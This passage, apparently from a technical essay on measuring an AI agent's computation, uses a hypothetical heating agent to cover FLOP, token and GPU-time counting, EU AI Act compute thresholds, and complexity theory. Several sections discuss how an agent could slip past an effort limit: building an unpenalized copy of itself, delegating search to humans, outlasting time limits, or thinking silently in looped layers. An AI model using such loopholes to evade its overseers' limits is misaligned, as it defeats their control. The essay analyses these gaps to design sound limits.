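Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Frame-dependence need not be a serious problem, because speed depends on a frame too, and physicists have a formula for converting it from one frame to another. But a total of 103 units can't be converted into a total for both servers unless someone recorded what the copy used, so it makes sense to keep a separate figure for each component.

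*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, treats agency as a property of the combined system of people and tools. It subtracts separate costs for observing, acting, computing and keeping things in memory from the agent's reward. Reading search results would count as an observing cost, but that cost covers the information the agent takes in, so the search company's 5 units of computing would need to be counted separately.

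### Thinking that changes the world

All of these frames assume that the agent affects the rest of the world only through its actions. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which this is false. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten with action P, or crack the box open and take all ten with action X. Action X requires reversing a hash, which takes far more computation than computing one. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's reward is 0 if it overheats, and otherwise 1 for P and 10 for X.

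The usual formal models can't describe this heating-up game. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, for example, scores an agent by the rewards it earns across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It treats the agent as a function from past observations to actions. Suppose one program takes a single prize immediately, while another works on the hash for an hour, gives up and then takes a single prize. They choose the same action, so they are the same function and must get the same score, but in the game the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. Giving the agent a heat sensor would not help, because the agent's computing can't heat anything in the model.

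Soares gives another example of the same problem, in which an agent tries to predict its surroundings by considering only environments that compute for at most t steps between its turns. Running all of those environments takes the agent more than t steps per turn. The agent's real environment computes the agent, so it also takes more than t steps, and the agent has assigned zero probability to its own existence.

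Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already proposed a formal model without this separation. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which could then alter them, although an outside machine still did the agent's computing. They then removed the outside machine and had the environment compute the agent as well. In the resulting formula, π₁ is the agent's initial program and πₜ is its complete state at step t:

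$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent's history so far into the state πₜ. The utility u measures how good the history is, from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The value of a history is the probability-weighted average of what comes next. The best agent is the highest-value initial program of at most l̃ bits. An earlier version of the model needed a time limit on the agent's thinking, but this one doesn't because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

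The heating-up game fits this model. Suppose winning ten prizes has utility 1 and winning one has utility 0.1, with all the weight on the end of the game. If a program that attacks the hash has a 5% chance of succeeding before the computer overheats, its value is 0.05, so a program that immediately takes one prize is better, with a value of 0.1. On a server with better cooling, the chance might be 40%, and attacking the hash would have a value of 0.4. The formula has no separate penalty for computing, so heat matters only because it affects how many prizes are won.

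Orseau and Ring's model doesn't determine how much of the computation belongs to the agent. The length limit applies only to the initial program, and they note that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear once the two interact. After that, πₜ is just the part of the environment that the utility function is applied to, which could be all of it. Soares adds that someone must supply ρ to use the formula, and ρ already contains all our beliefs about the world, so the formula gives little guidance on how an embedded agent should form such beliefs.

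### Computing that would not have happened otherwise

If an agent's effects don't stop at a boundary, we could instead count the computation it causes. Let K(a) be the total computation everywhere during some period if the agent does a, and let a₀ be a default, such as never being switched on that day. Counterfactual attribution assigns the agent the difference, K(a) − K(a₀). For the heating agent, this is 100 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 100 = 208 units, plus any extra thinking by the engineer. It excludes the 300 units the agent used to write the notes before the day began.

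The table compares this total with the totals from two other criteria. It has no columns for screening-off and Cartesian frames because both let us draw the boundary around whichever machines we like.

| Computing | Units | First server | Causal discovery | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own thinking | 100 | counts | counts | counts |
| Calculator | 1 | counts | unassigned | counts |
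| Reading the notes | 2 | counts | unassigned | counts |
| Search engine | 5 | no | another agent's | counts |
| Copy | 100 | no | counts | counts |
| Engineer | unknown | no | counts if she shares the goal | only extra thinking counts |
| Total, without the engineer | 208 | 103 | 200 to 203 | 208 |

Counterfactual attribution gives the wrong answer when the same amount of computing would have happened without the agent. If the company that rents out the second server always keeps it full, another customer's job would have used the same 100 units without the copy. The difference is then zero, and the copy appears to have used no computation. The same applies to the engineer, whose brain would have been busy with something else. We could instead count any computing that would have been about something different without the agent, but that would include far too much. For example, if the engineer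 mentioned the odd email at dinner and her family discussed heat pumps for the rest of the evening, their thinking would count too.

It is also hard to say exactly what would have happened otherwise. Soares asks what it means for a deterministic agent, in a deterministic world, to output something that it doesn't in fact output. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and reasons about itself as part of the world. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so calculating the expected result of taking the $10 means dividing by zero. An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions may prove that it would get nothing if it took the $10, and so take the $5. The statement it proves is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, since in logic anything follows from a false assumption.

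An AI that calculated its own effort this way might make similar mistakes. Its operators can avoid some of them by saving the state of the software, blocking the command that starts the copy, and running everything again. They can't do the same with the engineer, who has already read the email.

### Delegates and successors

The choice of criterion matters most when an agent can get something else to do its thinking, such as when an AI builds a second AI to do its hard optimizing. Arbital proposes that the power of any optimizer an AI creates should count against that AI, including unintended optimizers inside it or in its surroundings. An AI that builds a mild successor might still count as mild. But even a thermostat keeps part of the world in a particular state, so it could be called an optimizer. If thermostats don't count, an AI could add a lot of optimization without ever building a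 complete agent. If the heating agent installs a thermostat that uses one unit of computing a year for twenty years, the thermostat will use four times as much computing as the agent's search did.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* raises the opposite danger, that the count also includes all future human thinking. This is hard to avoid because the copy and the engineer play much the same role. The AI sends each a message, and each thinks and sends back an answer that would not otherwise exist.

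A rule that excludes human thinking would create a loophole, because the AI could ask the engineer to write and run a search program for it. Counting programs that humans run would make the AI responsible for a great deal of ordinary human activity. A time limit would exclude the engineer's later conversations, but it would also exclude a successor that waits until the limit has passed. Counting only those who share the AI's goal would include helpful people and exclude a hired search service with no goal related to heating.

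Even within a single machine, a designer may want to limit the computation used to choose a plan but not the computation used to carry it out. Kinniment expects these to be hard to separate, so in practice a penalty would probably apply to both. A reader of the post pointed out that an agent that wants to think efficiently need not want the agents it creates to do the same, so it might build a copy of itself without the penalty.

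Arbital describes a much stricter arrangement that would avoid many of these cases. The AI would do all its thinking locally, using fixed and known algorithms that never maximize, and would build nothing in its environment that does more complex computation than a pocket calculator. This would allow the heating agent its calculator but forbid it to start a copy of itself. It would not clearly settle the status of the search engine or the engineer, because the agent consults them but doesn't build them.

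## Counting operations, time, tokens and search steps

Suppose we measure only the computation done by the heating agent's own language model, leaving out the copy, the search engine and the engineer. The model has 8 billion parameters. The agent compares 20 plans for heating the house and writes 500 tokens about each, or 10,000 tokens in total. We can't determine how many operations this took, or how long, from the number of plans or the number of tokens alone.

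### Floating-point operations

Most language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer that takes in 4 numbers and puts out 3 has a grid of 12 parameters. Each output is the sum of the 4 inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter, so the layer does 12 multiplications and 9 additions. Engineers round this to one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 24 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A dense transformer, one that uses all its N parameters for every token, therefore needs about 2N FLOPs for each token it writes.

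In training, a backward pass follows each forward pass. For every layer, it works out how the error would change with the layer's parameters and how it would change with the layer's inputs. As How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows, each of these takes another matrix multiplication as large as the first, so the total is 2N + 2N + 2N. This gives the two standard approximations, which go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

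$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{writing}} \approx 2NT,$$

where D is the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens written. The heating agent's 10,000 tokens take 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Training its model on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³, about 4.5 billion times as many.

Even the factor of two is a convention. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some profilers, which measure what software does on a chip, count a multiplication and the addition after it as one FLOP because the hardware performs both in a single instruction. Such a profiler would report 0.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for the same answer. Epoch AI also found that profilers can be very inaccurate and miss some operations.

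The approximations leave out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the ones before it, and the arithmetic this requires depends on the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention to all other arithmetic as T/8D for a typical design, where T is now the number of tokens to compare with and D is the network's width, the number of values that represent each token. At a width of 4,096, which is plausible for a model of this size, attention adds an average of about 15% over the 10,000 tokens. With 33,000 earlier tokens, attention requires as much arithmetic as everything else, and with 100,000 it requires three times as much. An agent that keeps a long record of its work may therefore do several times as much arithmetic as the 2N approximation gives.

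The original rule also left out the tables that convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), counting this way understates the computation of a 5-million-parameter model by 93.5%, but that of a 900-million-parameter model by only about 8%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller formula in which the terms for context and vocabulary shrink relative to 2N as the model grows. The choice of formula can still affect results. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent of a fitted curve relating performance to computation ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on how the FLOPs were counted.

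A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, typically two per layer, so N has to be the number of parameters used per token, not the total. To save memory during training, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6N to 8N operations per token without changing what the model learns.

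### Seconds and processor-hours

Suppose the agent runs on an H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA sells for AI. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, meaning that many of the weights are zeros the chip can skip. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high (NVIDIA, 2024). At about 989 trillion operations per second, the chip could do all the arithmetic for the answer in 0.16 seconds.

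Writing the answer takes at least 48 seconds. Each parameter takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), so the weights come to 16 GB. This is far too much to keep next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the chip has to read the weights from its main memory for every token. At 3.35 TB per second, each reading takes 4.8 milliseconds. The model has to finish each token before it starts the next, so it needs 10,000 readings. This takes almost 300 times as long as the arithmetic alone would, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak rate.

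If the model were reading the same 10,000 tokens as a prompt, it could process them all together at each layer, and the main limit would be how fast the chip does arithmetic. The FLOP and token counts would be the same, but the job could take a fraction of a second.

A provider can also use each reading of the weights for several customers' answers at once, which is called batching. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the least time for one step, in which each of B answers gains one token:

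$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{B \times \text{cache}}{W} + \max\!\left(\frac{2BN}{R},\ \frac{\text{weights}}{W}\right).$$

W is the rate at which the chip reads memory, and R is the rate at which it does arithmetic. Each answer has its own cache, which holds the results from earlier tokens that the model needs for attention. The second term depends on whichever takes longer, doing the arithmetic or reading the weights. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the arithmetic takes longer once the chip is generating more than about 295 answers at once.

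Suppose the cache grows by 0.13 MB per token, as it would in a model with 32 layers that each store 8 sets of 128-number keys and values. The heating agent then needs about 50 seconds if it has the chip to itself. If 39 other agents are writing equally long answers, all 40 finish after about 126 seconds. The heating agent waits two and a half times as long and uses the same number of FLOPs, but its share of the chip's time falls from 50 seconds to just over 3. The chip's 80 GB of memory has room for the weights and about 48 full-length caches, so it can't hold enough of these agents at once for arithmetic to become the limit.

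Wall-clock time and processor-time therefore need to be measured separately. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* defines wall-clock time as the time from the start of a computation to its completion. If 1,000 passes run in parallel and each takes a second, the wall-clock time is one second, not one millisecond. An agent can reduce its wall-clock time without thinking less by working on all 20 plans at once, which would take about 2.5 seconds. Its operator can also spread the model over more chips, but Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that communication delays between chips limit the gain.

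Wall-clock time is a useful measure because it matters to an agent in a world that doesn't pause while it thinks. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, prefer tests in which the game keeps running while the agent decides, because this naturally penalizes slow agents. But they want the units of a time budget to depend as little as possible on the hardware, and suggest counting processor instructions executed. They also warn against weighting an agent's score by the resources it uses, because a "hyperactive" agent that acts very fast and at random could multiply its low reward by a large number.

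Processor-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours each one runs, so four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days. Data centres already record this for billing. But a count of GPU-days doesn't specify the GPU model. By Epoch AI's averages, the chips used in published research became about forty times faster at 32-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2021. Moving an unchanged program to a newer chip reduces its processor-hours, and so does sharing the chip.

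### Why a FLOP is not a fixed unit

Counting operations avoids this dependence on the chip's speed, but some FLOPs take much more of a chip's capacity than others. On the H100's specialized matrix circuits, the peak rate without sparsity is 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, about 989 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. A 64-bit operation therefore takes about 15 times as much of the chip's capacity as a 16-bit one, but a plain FLOP count treats them as equal.

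The chip can also work with 8-bit integers, and NVIDIA lists that speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) because these are not floating-point operations. If an engineer converts the model's weights and arithmetic to 8-bit integers, its FLOP count falls almost to zero, though it still performs nearly the same calculation on each plan, with some loss of precision. A chess engine that scores positions in whole numbers could examine 60 million of them without any FLOPs. Counting all arithmetic operations would include this work, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give an operation that uses fewer bits.

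An operation count also depends on how it treats sparsity. If half of a network's weights are zeros and the chip skips them, counting all the operations in the original matrix gives twice the total of counting only those the chip performed.

FLOP counts also leave out moving data, which took up nearly all of the heating agent's 48 seconds. Looking up a token's entry in the input table counts as zero operations, though the chip must still fetch the entry. Converting processor-time into FLOPs therefore requires knowing what share of its peak rate the chip achieved. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization, which MaxText's *Performance metrics* defines as the measured number of tokens per second divided by the number the hardware could process at its peak rate. Multiplying the agent's time alone on the chip by the peak rate would give about 300 times too many FLOPs. Utilization is much higher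 in training, where Epoch AI's examples, now several years old, mostly fall between 25% and 62% for large models.

### Tokens and silent computing

Tokens are easier to count than FLOPs, but a token from a dense 80-billion-parameter model takes ten times the arithmetic of a token from an 8-billion-parameter one. The same sentence can also have fewer tokens if the model's vocabulary contains longer word-pieces.

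Within a single ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once. A model that needs more computation for a hard problem has to write more tokens, so the length of its written reasoning gives some idea of how much it computed. This relationship doesn't hold for recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, because they can send a token through the same block of layers many times before producing the next one.

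*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) trained such a model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and found that extra loops could dramatically improve its performance on reasoning tasks without the model having to write out its reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) estimates that Huginn, at up to 50 loops, uses about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. The 2N rule gives 7 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token for 3.5 billion parameters, but 10¹¹ for 50 billion. An estimate based only on the number of tokens and parameters could therefore be too low by a factor of about 14. The extra loops would still increase the running time, because they run one after another.

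*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a similar design in which the number of loops can increase after training without adding parameters or lengthening the input or output. It contrasts this with models such as Coconut, which reason in extra token positions that contain no words. Those positions lengthen the context, so an operator can count them but not read them. To measure a looped model's computation, the operator has to record the number of loops for each token.

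The number of loops is also an unreliable measure of useful thinking. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance typically peaks at a certain number of loops and then falls sharply. The standard rule for training compute fails too, because training a recurrent model can take as many FLOPs as training an ordinary model ten times its size, according to *Solve the Loop* (2026). Huginn's developers call their model a proof of concept, but it shows that a limit on tokens need not limit computation.

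### Search nodes

A node is one situation or partial plan that a search program examines. The program can count nodes by adding one to a counter whenever it reaches a new one, but the programmer has to decide what counts as reaching a node. If a chess position has 30 legal moves, a program that lists them all and follows one has generated 30 new positions but explored only one. The programmer must also decide whether to count a position again when the program recognizes it from earlier and looks it up in memory.

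Nodes correspond more closely than FLOPs to the everyday idea of considering an option, but evaluating a node can take any amount of work. Stockfish's neural network made each position slower to evaluate, and a language model takes far longer. Each of the heating agent's 20 nodes takes 500 tokens, or 8 × 10¹² FLOPs. Limiting the agent to 10 nodes doesn't reduce its computation if it assesses two plans at each node. An evaluation could also contain a whole search.

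The table gives approximate readings for the 20 heating plans. It uses the 2N rule for FLOPs, and the row for a looped model assumes that the whole network repeats.

| How the agent works | FLOPs | Wall-clock seconds | GPU-seconds | Tokens | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in turn, chip to itself | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Plans in turn, 39 other agents on the chip | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 126 | 3 | 10,000 | 20 |
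| All plans at once | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 8-bit integers | near 0 | 26 | 26 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Half the tokens, two loops for each | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 49 | 49 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Two plans at each node | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 10 |

### A count with legal force

The European Union's AI Act bases duties on how much computation was used to train a model, so developers have to estimate that amount despite these difficulties. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs is presumed to be general-purpose, and the law presumes that one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs carries systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality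 and capabilities".

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips N by the seconds they run L, their peak speed H and their average utilization U:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

In one worked example, the European Commission estimates that a language model trained for 370,000 H100 GPU-hours used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, assuming 50% utilization of each GPU's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The architecture-based method instead counts the operations in the network. For some large dense transformers, this count is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs to train. All operations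 count equally, whatever their floating-point precision.

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the higher threshold. An error in the assumed utilization can exceed this margin by itself. If the H100s had run at 30% utilization, the default Epoch AI suggests for large language models, the total would have been about 4 × 10²³ instead of 6.5 × 10²³.

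The annex also seems to contain a mistake about when the 6ND rule applies. Its condition is that a transformer has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. The condition in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* instead compares that twelfth with the network's width, which is much smaller than the parameter count. A billion-parameter model would meet the Commission's condition even with a context of a hundred million tokens, where attention would account for nearly all of the arithmetic.

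The annex also specifies which computation counts toward a model's total. The lower threshold covers computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, while the higher one covers, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The computation used to train earlier models also counts if the provider merges their weights into the new one.

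The Commission doesn't count evaluations and safety testing if they only diagnose the model. It also excludes experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them, which is the kind of help the heating engineer gives. Repeating calculations to save memory doesn't count either, though a utilization figure taken from the hardware may include it.

A model's legal total can also fall without any reduction in the computation used to produce it. In distillation, a large parent model helps to train a smaller one, and the parent's training need not count. A company could use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train the parent and pass many of its abilities to a small model whose legal total stays below 10²⁵. The computation used to generate private training data for the small model would count, but it would not if the company made the data publicly accessible.

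## How cost depends on the machine and the algorithm

Even an accurate operation count depends on how much the machine can do in one operation and on which algorithm the program uses. Levin's lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) illustrate the machine's effect with the task of checking whether a string of letters is the same word written twice, like "tomtom".

To check whether the two halves of a string are identical, a Turing machine with one tape first has to find the middle. It capitalizes the letter at one end, moves to the other end and does the same, and repeats this until the capitals meet. It then moves back and forth between the halves, comparing one letter at a time. The number of steps grows with the square of the string's length. A pointer machine can store links to places in its memory and follow a link in one step. It keeps links to where it left off in each half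 instead of moving back and forth, so its steps grow only in proportion to the length. For a string of a million letters, the Turing machine takes roughly a trillion steps and the pointer machine a few million.

### The invariance thesis

Computer scientists accept gaps like this one within a limit called the invariance thesis, which Slot and van Emde Boas proposed in 1984. *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time* (Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab, 2021) states that any reasonable model of computation can simulate any other reasonable model with at most a polynomial increase in time (steps) and a constant-factor increase in space (memory). If a program takes t steps on one reasonable machine, another can simulate it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of t, such as t² or t³, using at most a fixed multiple of the memory.

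This is a thesis rather than a theorem because "reasonable" has no agreed definition. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) observes that the literature often leaves the word vague, though a measure that is out of proportion to the time a physical machine would take is unlikely to qualify. A machine that can add numbers of any length in one step is suspect, but doubling a number adds only one binary digit, which limits the distortion. One-step multiplication distorts the step count much more. A machine that starts with 2 and squares it 50 times gets a number with more than 10¹⁵ binary digits, and an ordinary machine that writes one digit per step would need over 10¹⁵ steps to write it down. Each further squaring doubles the number of digits, so the ordinary machine's time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of squarings, and the multiplying machine does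 not satisfy the thesis.

It isn't always this easy to tell whether a step is reasonable. Functional programming languages are based on the lambda calculus, which computes by substituting arguments into functions. *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed (Long Version)* (2014) points out that these languages are so far from physical machines that it is unclear how to measure an algorithm's cost. A single substitution can copy a long expression into many places, so counting it as one step seems as dubious as counting multiplication as one step. But for one family of evaluation strategies, Biernacka and colleagues designed a machine whose overhead is polynomial in the number of substitutions and the size of the starting expression, so the number of substitutions is a reasonable measure of time for those strategies.

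A polynomial gap between the number of steps two machines need can still be enormous. A random-access machine is an idealized computer that can go straight to any place in its memory. A Turing machine with several tapes can simulate one in quadratic time. *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Dershowitz and Falkovich, 2012) uses this result in its proof. A job of 10⁶ steps on the random-access machine may therefore take about 10¹² steps on the Turing machine. At a billion steps per second, the first takes a thousandth of a second and the second takes about 17 minutes.

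Levin warns his students that "Squaring matters!" He estimates that the gates of a PC together run through about 10²³ clock cycles in a short time. The square of that number is roughly the number of photons the Sun emits in a second, which he takes as the limit on a computer built around the whole solar system.

The thesis works well for separating problems that take polynomial time from those that take longer, because every reasonable machine puts the same problems in the first group. But it is far too loose for limiting an agent's effort. If a designer tests an agent on a multitape Turing machine and decides that 10¹² steps is a safe limit, the same limit on a random-access machine might allow a computation that would have taken 10²⁴ steps on the Turing machine. Real AI chips differ from each other much less than these two machines do, mostly by constant factors like those for numerical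 precision.

### Taking bigger steps

Constant factors cause trouble too, because a designer can remove any of them by making the steps bigger. The linear speedup theorem covers Turing machines with two or more tapes. If such a machine takes f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any number c there is another machine with the same number of tapes that does the same job in at most

$$\frac{f(n)}{c} + 2n + 3$$

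steps. The digit-swapping machine that handled two digits per cell used the same trick. In general, the new machine packs m neighbouring cells into one, with a separate symbol for every possible combination of their contents. It spends about 2n + 3 steps rewriting its input in packed form. It then reads the packed cell under its head and the cells on either side, which takes four moves. The old machine's head could not have left these three packed cells within m steps, so the new machine's lookup table can give the result of all m steps at once. Writing that result takes at most two more moves. Six steps therefore replace m, and making m larger than 6c gives the promised speedup.

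The speedup requires a much larger lookup table. A machine that runs 100 times faster has to pack more than 600 of the old machine's cells into each of its own. If each old cell held a 0, a 1 or a blank, the new machine needs about 10²⁸⁶ symbols, and its table needs at least one line for each. Levin puts the number of atoms in the visible universe below 2³⁰⁶, or about 10⁹². So the theorem doesn't help in building a fast computer, but it means that a step count has no definite meaning until we specify how much a step may do.

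### Time and memory

Memory use depends less on the machine than running time does. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) explains that essentially every model of computation can solve the same problems with a given amount of memory, up to a constant factor, if we count the total number of bits stored. But a program's memory use may have little to do with how much it computes. A program with a 100-bit counter can run for 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps.

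Williams proved that long computations need much less memory than most computer scientists had assumed. Any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in an amount of memory proportional to at most

$$\sqrt{t \log t}.$$

Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had found the previous best general result, t/log t, 50 years earlier. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old formula gives about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6.3 million.

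The proof divides the run into blocks of b steps. The result of each block depends on the machine's state at the end of the previous block and on a few stretches of tape that earlier blocks wrote. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, so the run can be treated as a tree about t/b levels deep, with about b bits at each node. Evaluating the tree by storing intermediate results at every level would take b × t/b = t cells, which saves no space. Cook and Mertz had recently found a method that needs only about b + (t/b) log b cells. The two terms balance when b is about √(t log t).

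The method saves memory but takes more time, because it may recompute the same block many times. For a computation of a trillion steps, the tree is about 160,000 levels deep, and if it branches at most of them, it has far too many nodes for any computer to visit. Recalculating discarded results while training a network also trades time for memory, but the trade is much less extreme.

Williams doesn't know how to extend the theorem to random-access machines in general. The theorem does apply, with slightly more memory, to machines whose order of memory reads and writes is easy to work out in advance. It also implies that some problems need memory only in proportion to n but take nearly n² steps on a multitape Turing machine. An operator who limits an agent's memory may therefore still leave it free to do a lot of computing, and the agent can reduce its memory use by computing more.

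### Blum's axioms

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum published a theory of computational cost that doesn't depend on a particular machine. It starts from a numbered list of all programs. A measure assigns a cost Φᵢ(n) to running program i on input n. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give Blum's two conditions:

1. The cost Φᵢ(n) has a value exactly when program i halts on input n.
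2. An algorithm can decide, for any i, n and m, whether Φᵢ(n) = m.

The number of steps meets both conditions. To check whether a run takes m steps, we run the program for m steps and see whether it halts on the last one. The number of tape cells used also qualifies, provided that we leave it undefined for runs that never halt. A measure that assigns zero to every run breaks the first condition because it gives a value even to runs that never halt.

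Assigning a cost of zero only to runs that halt breaks the second condition. Checking whether the cost was zero would tell us whether the program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. Program length fails for the same reasons. A program has a length whether or not it halts, and if we count the length only when it does, we again need to know whether it halts to check the cost.

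The axioms still allow some strange measures, such as the square of the step count. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that a computable function relates any two measures, so a low value under one puts some limit on the value under the other. They add that this has little practical meaning, because the function can be as large as you like. Blum's axioms therefore don't determine which measure to use, but any theorem that follows from them applies to steps, memory and every other measure that satisfies them.

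### Problems with no fastest program

Blum's best-known theorem is about whether a problem has a cost of its own. It would be natural to define this as the cost of the fastest program that solves the problem. The speedup theorem shows that there may be no such program. For every computable function r, there is a computable function f with the following property. Whenever a program i computes f, another program j also computes f, and

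$$r(\Phi_j(n)) \le \Phi_i(n)$$

for all but finitely many inputs n.

Suppose r squares its input. If one program for f takes 10¹² steps on a large enough input, some other program takes at most 10⁶ on the same input. The theorem also applies to that second program, so a third is faster still, and the sequence never ends. With a different choice of r, each program could take only the logarithm of the time taken by the one before it.

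Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove the theorem by constructing f. They measure cost in tape cells and use a sequence of allowances h, which starts at h(1) = 1 and continues with h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1. When r is squaring, the allowances are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 and so on. The proof goes as follows:

1. Number all the Turing machines, and work out f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on in order.
2. To find f(n), look for the lowest-numbered machine i below n that is still on the list and finishes on input n with fewer than h(n − i) cells. If there is one, let f(n) be its output plus 1 and cross it off the list. Otherwise, let f(n) be 0.
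3. Every machine that gets crossed off has given a wrong answer, so it doesn't compute f. If machine i does compute f, it must use at least h(n − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs, since otherwise its turn to be crossed off would eventually come.
4. Choose any number k. Some of machines 1 to k get crossed off at some point, and after the last of these, at input v, none of the k machines affects f again. A new program can therefore store the answers up to v in a table and ignore machines 1 to k from then on. It has to simulate only the later machines, which have smaller allowances. It can reuse the same tape for each of them, so h(n − k) cells are enough.
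5. For any machine i that computes f, let k = i + 1. The new program uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells, while machine i uses at least h(n − i), which is more than r(h(n − i − 1)).

For example, suppose machine 3 computes f and input 10 is past all the exceptions. Machine 3 then needs at least h(7) tape cells, or about 210 billion, while the new program needs at most h(6), or 458,330. Since a computable function relates any two measures, the result holds for all measures. Asperti (2015), in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, used a computer proof assistant to check a version in which the faster program may give finitely many wrong answers. Adding a table that corrects those answers gives the full theorem. He concludes that computational problems do not, in general, have an inherent complexity.

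By the speedup theorem, a better program can make up for even an enormous difference in machine speed. Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine one computer that performs an astronomical number of operations per second and another that performs one operation every hundred years. A computable function relates their running times. If the speedup for a function f is larger than this difference, then for every program that computes f on the fast computer, there is a program for f on the slow one that finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs.

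### What the speedup theorem leaves alone

Nobody has a practical reason to compute the f in this proof. Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, calls the problem "entirely unnatural (but well-defined)". In *Ten Years of Speedup*, van Emde Boas (1975) thought it highly unlikely that problems built this way would be mathematically interesting. Yet in one topological sense, almost all computable yes-or-no problems allow speedup. Other problems do have a definite cost. Levin presents a 1959 theorem by Michael Rabin, which shows how to construct, for any suitable cost function, a problem that programs can solve at that cost but not at a lower one, apart from constant factors.

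We can also know that a faster program exists without being able to find it. Blum proved that for large enough speedups, no algorithm can turn every program for f into a faster one. The difficulty in the proof above is the table, because its length depends on when the last crossing-off among machines 1 to k happens, and we can't tell in advance which of those machines will ever be crossed off.

Van Emde Boas describes a way to avoid storing the table. The program stores only the number of machines from 1 to k that will ever be crossed off, and simulates all of them until that many have been crossed off. If k is 20, the number is between 0 and 20, so one of 21 programs is the right one, but we don't know which. That program is short, but it is slow up to some unknown point. The version with the full table is fast on nearly all inputs, but its size is unpredictable. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved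 that for large enough speedups, no method can put a computable limit on both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is not faster.

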